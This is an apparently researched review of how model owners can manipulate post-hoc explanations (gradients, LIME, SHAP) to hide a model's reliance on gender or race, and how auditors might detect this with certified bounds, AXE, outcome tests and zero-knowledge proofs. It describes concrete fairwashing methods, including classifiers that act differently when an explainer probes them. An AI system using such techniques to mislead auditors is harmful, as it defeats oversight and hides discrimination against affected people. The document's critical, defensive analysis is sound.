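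The six methods are also less independent than they look. The version of SHAP in these experiments was Expected Gradients, a method from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). The SHAP software's documentation describes it as an extension of Integrated Gradients that approximates SHAP values. Five of the six methods therefore use gradients, which the attack flattens. Only LIME explained the model purely by running it on altered inputs, and gender stayed in the top five most often under LIME. Dimanov and colleagues rely on LIME alone when they conclude that the attack also works on methods based on altered inputs.

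The attack cost some accuracy, and it changed more decisions than the loss of accuracy suggests. These are the average results on test data, with ranges covering the different sensitive features:

| Dataset | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.7–3.1 | 10.3–10.7% |
| Bank marketing | 2.2–2.3 | 7.4–7.5% |
| COMPAS | 2.7–3.2 | 18.4–19.0% |
| German credit | 4.2–5.8 | 15.9–17.7% |

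Accuracy can stay almost level while many predictions change, because new errors and new correct answers offset each other. When Dimanov and colleagues hid race in COMPAS, 18.4% of test predictions changed and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Among 1,000 defendants, about 105 correct predictions would become wrong and 78 wrong ones would become right. They describe the number of changed predictions as small and conclude that the models had not changed significantly overall. But one of their two requirements for the attack was that the modified model give outputs similar to the original's on every input, and a changed prediction probably would not seem similar to the defendant it concerned.

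### Did the modified models still use the feature?

If a modified model had stopped using gender, it should be about as accurate as a model that never had access to gender. To check this, Dimanov and colleagues trained comparison models on data in which the sensitive feature had the same value for everyone. In networks with five hidden layers, the modified models were clearly more accurate than these comparison models and about as accurate as the originals. The team took this as a sign that the modified models still used the sensitive feature.

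The appendix to the workshop version weakens this argument. In deeper networks, Dimanov and colleagues found that the original and comparison models had overlapping accuracy, so access to the feature made little difference. The modified models were more accurate than both. The team suggests that the penalty acted as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting accidental patterns in the training data. If so, a modified model could outperform the comparison model without using gender at all. It would have been fairer to give the comparison models the same extra training, with the penalty on a harmless feature.

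Partial dependence plots provide better evidence. To make one for gender, a researcher sets everyone's gender to male and averages the model's outputs, then does the same with female. If the model ignores gender, the two averages must be equal. Dimanov and colleagues published plots of this kind for networks with five hidden layers. In those plots, the modified models' outputs still varied with the sensitive feature, so the models had not stopped using it.

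It is less clear how many real decisions depended on the feature. Setting everyone's gender to female creates records of women whose family status is "husband", and a model could respond to gender mainly in impossible cases like these. A more direct test, which the team did not report, would switch gender only where the new record was plausible and count how many decisions changed. The team's results show that a model can make some use of a sensitive feature despite low scores, but they do not measure how much discrimination those scores hid.

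### What happened to unfairness

Dimanov and colleagues used six fairness measures, including the three in the five-person example, and found no consistent pattern in how the attack changed a model's unfairness. It rose for some sensitive features, fell for others and stayed about level for the rest. The paper's title, which refers to models that "conceal unfairness", might wrongly suggest that the attack preserves a model's unfairness and hides it.

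Dimanov and colleagues describe their illustrative results differently in the two versions of the paper. In the workshop version, they say that the modified model was more often the less fair one on equal opportunity and demographic parity. In the conference version, they say that the original was somewhat less fair on both measures. They also report in the workshop appendix that the attack consistently made shallower networks more unfair, while deeper ones became more unfair on some measures and less unfair on others. They called this surprising and left it for later work.

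Retraining produced a somewhat different model, which could be fairer or less fair than the original, so a company could not count on this method to change a discriminatory model's explanations without otherwise changing the model. The apparent importance of the sensitive feature fell in all ten combinations, regardless of how unfairness changed, so an auditor could not tell from a low score whether the model had become more or less fair.

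### Clearer cases of concealment

The explanation attack resembles two others from the same period. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already retrained image classifiers to change their explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that behave differently when an explanation method is probing them. In some respects, both give cleaner evidence of concealment than the explanation attack does.

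Heo and colleagues added a penalty on the explanation, for example to make it highlight the edge of every picture. This lowered accuracy by around two percentage points. To check whether one modified model had changed its reasoning, they altered pixels in order of importance and recorded how much the output fell. The order from the original model's explanation reduced the output almost equally well on both models, while the order from the manipulated explanation did worse than a random order. The modified model was therefore still relying on much the same pixels as before, and its new explanation was wrong. Their paper opens with an example that hides race and sex in the Adult data, so hiding sensitive features was not a new idea in 2020. Dimanov and colleagues went further by measuring fairness before and after the attack.

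Slack and colleagues exploited the altered inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP create, which often look unlike real data. They started with a classifier whose rule they had written themselves. On COMPAS, it labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. They then trained a detector to recognise altered inputs:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

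Here f is the racist rule and ψ is a harmless rule that uses an invented feature unrelated to race. When LIME probes the combined classifier e, most of the outputs it receives come from the harmless rule. In the version designed to fool LIME, the invented feature replaced race as the most important feature for every test defendant, and the classifier agreed with the racist rule on all of them. The version designed to fool Kernel SHAP removed race from first place for 84% of defendants and agreed with the racist rule on 91%. Across all three datasets, agreement for the SHAP versions ranged from 75% to 91%. The classifier's makers chose its rule, so there is no doubt about what it used. The experiment also covers Kernel SHAP, which Dimanov and colleagues did not test.

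LIME and SHAP still fail this kind of test. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes ten experiments with classifiers of the same type for credit scoring and criminal justice. With one exception, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of cases.

A model's owner can even change its explanations without changing any real decision. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model scores applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with men coded as 1 and women as −1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which always equals 0.4 × income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the formula, because this is zero for every real applicant. For a man with an income of 1 in the model's units, gradient times input used to give 0.9 to gender and 0.1 to income. It now gives 0.9 to gender, 400.1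 to income and −400 to taxes, so gender looks negligible even though the decision is the same.

Anders and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, then for any classifier there is another that gives identical outputs on the data and has almost any chosen gradient explanation. This is possible because the data don't constrain the model's slopes in the remaining directions. The guarantee is strongest for images, which have many thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer ways. It is weaker for a table with a dozen columns, unless some of them duplicate each other, as income and taxes do. The proof also shows only that a suitable classifier exists. Retraining still has to find one, and in the explanation attack it changed between 7% and 19% of the models' predictions.

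*The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes an attack that targets fairness measures as well as explanations. In a model trained on diabetes data from Bangladesh, the attack reduced the SHAP value of a protected feature to effectively zero. It also brought the results of IBM's fairness toolkit, which Dimanov and colleagues had used to measure unfairness, close to their ideal values. An auditor who checked both the SHAP values and the differences in outcomes between groups could therefore have been misled by both.

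## Can such concealment be prevented or detected?

In their conference paper, Dimanov and colleagues called for tests of how well explanation methods withstand manipulation. Researchers have since tried to limit how far an explanation can change and to detect misleading ones. Others argue that auditors should rely on something other than explanations.

### Bounds on an explanation

Weller helped develop a way to calculate how much an explanation can change. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) asked in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* how much a gradient could change if someone slightly altered a network's inputs or its weights, the numbers it learns in training.

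Their method replaces exact numbers with intervals. If weights may change by up to 2.5%, for example, a weight of 2 becomes the interval from 1.95 to 2.05. The method then calculates lower and upper limits on the possible values at each step of the forward pass, which computes the network's output, and then of the backward pass, which computes the gradient. This gives an interval for each feature's gradient, and together these intervals contain every gradient that a permitted change could produce. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network four times.

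The intervals can certify that no permitted change will push the explanation to a given target or move it by more than a stated amount. Suppose the gradient for gender must lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and the gradient for income between 0.5 and 0.9. An attacker wants the explanation (0, 1), which would make gender look irrelevant. The closest possible explanation is (0.1, 0.9), whose mean squared distance from the target is 0.01. If the attack must reach a distance of 0.005 or less to count as successful, it cannot succeed.

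The bounds are sound because they include every reachable gradient, but loose because they may also include unreachable ones. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, each ReLU can be on or off, and each adds 1 to the slope when it is on. The method treats the two as independent and so bounds the slope between 0 and 2, although exactly one is on at any nonzero input. A network that the method cannot certify may therefore still be safe.

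Wicker and colleagues also added the total width of the intervals to the training loss as a penalty. This makes a network almost linear around each training point, so its gradient changes less. They tested the approach on six datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Loss of test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Predict income | None found |
| German credit | Predict credit rating | None found |
| MNIST | Recognise digits | About 2% for each 0.01 added to the input range in training |
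| PneumoniaMNIST | Detect pneumonia in X-rays | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Classify skin conditions | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | Classify blood cells | 20% |

On BloodMNIST, the share of test images with a certificate against small input changes rose from 0% to 73%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a normally trained network resisted the attacks the team tried but could not be certified. Only training with the penalty produced certificates on all six datasets.

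The tests on financial data concerned the opposite of concealment, in which customers slightly changed their own details to make gender appear among the five most important features, so that a model would look discriminatory. A separate experiment came closer to concealment. The team made the training data unfair by giving some members of the majority group a good outcome and the same share of the minority group a bad one. The sensitive feature then made up a larger share of the gradient in networks trained with the penalty than in the other networks. Wicker and colleagues still advise using the method alongside a full fairness evaluation.

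### What a certificate leaves open

For the two medical datasets in their main experiments, Wicker and colleagues certified explanations against changes of up to 2.5% in the model's weights. They acknowledge that a model with a corrupted gradient will always exist outside the certified range. The explanation attack set no limit on how far retraining could move the weights.

A certificate also describes changes around one known model, whereas an auditor may receive only a model the company has already retrained. Certifying the retrained model would show that its low score for gender is stable, but not that the score is informative. In the earlier example, where the output is 3g² − 2g³, the slope stays within 0.16 of zero for any g within 0.025 of 0 or 1. A certificate could guarantee this even though the output is 0 for one gender and 1 for the other.

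The method covers only gradient explanations of networks with certain kinds of layers. The team scaled it to networks with just over half a million weights, but for large image networks such as VGG16, the bounds become too loose to be useful.

### Testing explanations on real data

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) proposed a test called AXE that does not require the original model. It checks whether the features an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's outputs on real data.

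Suppose an explanation ranks gender first for one applicant. AXE finds the people closest to the applicant on gender alone and predicts the model's output for the applicant from its outputs for those people. It repeats this for everyone in the dataset, using whichever feature each person's explanation ranks first. The score is the share of outputs predicted correctly. Users can also run the test with the top two or more features.

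AXE uses only real records, so it avoids the altered inputs that Slack and colleagues exploited. Two standard measures, PGI and PGU, still rely on such inputs. PGI changes the most important features and measures how much the output changes, and PGU does the same for the least important ones.

Rawal and colleagues tried all three measures on ten models built with the attack by Slack and colleagues. The models used the German credit data, COMPAS, and Communities and Crime, another criminal-justice dataset. Each model based its decisions on gender or race alone but led LIME or SHAP to highlight one or two harmless features. The team then wrote explanations by hand, some of which ranked the sensitive feature first and others a harmless one, and checked which kind scored higher on average. These are three of the ten models:

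| Model | Measure | Sensitive feature first | Harmless feature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, built to fool LIME | PGI | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| | AXE | 1.000 | 0.680 |
| COMPAS, built to fool SHAP | PGI | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| | AXE | 0.968 | 0.761 |
| Communities and Crime, built to fool SHAP | PGI | 0.089 | 0.006 |
| | AXE | 0.985 | 0.765 |

AXE preferred the correct explanations for all ten models, while PGI failed on three and PGU on seven. PGI did worse than its three failures suggest, because on two COMPAS models counted as successes, it scored explanations based on other, ordinary features more than ten times higher than those based on race.

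Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, describe the same results as a 100% success rate at detecting fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair through its explanations. The figure shows that AXE could choose the better of two explanations. The experiment included no honest models on which AXE could have raised a false alarm, so the figure is not a rate of catching dishonest companies. An auditor would also need either the correct explanation among the candidates or a rule for which scores are low enough to be suspicious.

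### Can a correlated feature mislead the test?

AXE measures how well features predict the model's output, so a feature can score well even if the model doesn't use it. For example, a model might use only gender, approving all 100 men who apply and refusing all 100 women, 90 of whom are listed as "wife". An explanation that ranks gender first would score 100%. One that ranks marital status first would score about 95%, because marital status gives the wrong prediction only for the ten women not listed as wives. If all 100 women were listed as wives, the two explanations would tie, and AXE could not show that the second was false.

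Selbæk and Hammer found that correlation also affects their own prediction-based test. They compared SHAP with partial dependence plots, and SHAP did slightly worse when features were independent but better on real data with correlated features.

Rawal and colleagues report no tests of AXE on models retrained with the explanation attack. Those models would probably be harder to assess, because they use many features and gender was rarely the most important one even before retraining. When race alone determines every decision, it predicts the outputs almost perfectly, but a feature that changes only a few decisions might barely affect the score.

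Checking how often an explanation agrees with the model is not enough to detect fairwashing either. A company can explain a complicated model by publishing a simpler one that imitates it. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) built such imitations to be less than half as unfair as the originals. The imitations still agreed with more than 92% of the original models' decisions on the Adult dataset and more than 81% on COMPAS. They agreed about as often on people whose data the team had not used to build them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed several ways to detect fairwashing but no one can rule it out completely.

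### Should auditors use explanations at all?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than any particular attack. Everyone wants an informative explanation when engineers debug their own model, but a bank that has refused someone a loan has a reason to choose one that the applicant cannot challenge.

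The bank can do this without falsifying anything, because a complicated model has no single true explanation. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the data used for comparison, and the model itself. In one experiment, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes. Yet their SHAP explanations could differ substantially for a patient even when both models made the same prediction.

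According to Bordt and colleagues, an outside examiner does not solve this problem. To check that an explanation relates to the model at all, the examiner must be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. But with that access, the examiner can test the decisions for discrimination directly, without the explanations. Seeing the source code and training data would allow further tests but still would not identify one correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues do think explanations are useful when everyone shares the same goal, and they leave open how much an examiner can learn from inputs and outputs alone.

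The best response to such concealment is to take away some of the bank's choices. *ExpProof* (2025) proposes fixing the explanation method in advance and having the company make a cryptographic commitment to its model. The commitment keeps the model secret but prevents the company from swapping it for another later. For each explanation, the company then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it ran the agreed method correctly on the committed model without revealing the model.

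This stops the company from choosing a convenient method after each decision or switching to another model for the explanation. But it could still commit to a model that it had retrained to hide gender. The score would then be misleading even though the proof confirmed that the company had calculated it correctly.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give a different reason not to look only at outcomes. A model might count debts more heavily against one of two applicants who differ only in their group, and this would be hidden if it approved both. But they also conclude that explanations produced after a decision cannot certify fairness. An examiner with access to the model could instead raise both applicants' debts step by step and see whether the model refused one at a lower level of debt than the other.

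### Measuring outcomes by group

An auditor can measure unfairness directly by comparing the model's decisions for different groups, using measures such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. In experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues, a neural network trained on COMPAS had a demographic parity gap of 28 percentage points between African-American and white defendants, and one trained on Adult had a gap of 16 points between men and women.

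This test would expose the lender that refuses every "wife", but it would not identify the feature responsible. Finding features that stand in for gender is harder. In simulated data, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) found that standard measures of average association missed stand-ins that were informative about only a small part of the population, such as a feature value that 1% of people had.

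Outcome tests have weaknesses too. Lenders rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, which makes equal opportunity hard to measure. The results also depend on which people are sampled. If a model approves 60% of both men and women, a sample of 100 from each group will show a gap of 14 points or more about one time in twenty.

A company may also give the auditor different answers than it gives customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tested a consistency check for this on the Adult dataset. The check detected one kind of manipulation 80% of the time and another 57%. Some newer attacks, such as the one in *The Unseen Hand*, also manipulate outcome measures.

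### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Companies may refuse to show auditors their models or training data. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023), which Weller co-authored, addresses this problem by combining fair training with a zero-knowledge proof. The researchers developed the method for decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions, such as whether their income exceeds a certain amount, and extended it to groups of trees.

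The training procedure limits unfairness as it builds the tree, and a setting controls how strict the limit is. The company then commits to the finished tree and its training data. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the company proves that the paths of the training records through the tree satisfy the stated fairness limits. For instance, it could prove, without revealing the tree's questions or anyone's data, that the approval rates of men and women differ by less than five percentage points.

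The proof checks the finished tree instead of replaying each step of its training. It can cover demographic parity or equalized odds. Equalized odds requires groups to have equal approval rates, both among people who merit approval and among those who do not. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey, reports that the proof takes less than two minutes.

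Similar proofs now work for much larger models. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) reports proving the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

Confidential-PROFITT does not use feature scores, so flattening a gradient would not help a company pass. But its guarantee applies to the training data, which the company supplies. If those records are false or don't represent later applicants, the decision tree could pass and still treat those applicants unfairly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* suggests that the proof could use data sampled by the auditor instead of the company's data.

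### What each check needs

The approaches require different kinds of access:

| Check | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Bounds on gradients | The network's structure and weights |
| AXE | A dataset, the model's outputs on it, and the explanations |
| Outcomes by group | Decisions and each person's group, plus who merited approval for some measures |
| ExpProof | A commitment to the model and a proof for each explanation |
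| Confidential-PROFITT | A commitment to the tree and training data, and a proof of fairness |

The auditor also needs to know that the company uses the same model for its real decisions. Bounds, AXE scores and outcome tests cannot show this by themselves. *OATH* (2024), which presents another system of fairness proofs, classifies Confidential-PROFITT's certificate as covering training only. A company could therefore prove that one tree is fair and use another for its customers, unless it also had to prove that each decision came from the certified tree.
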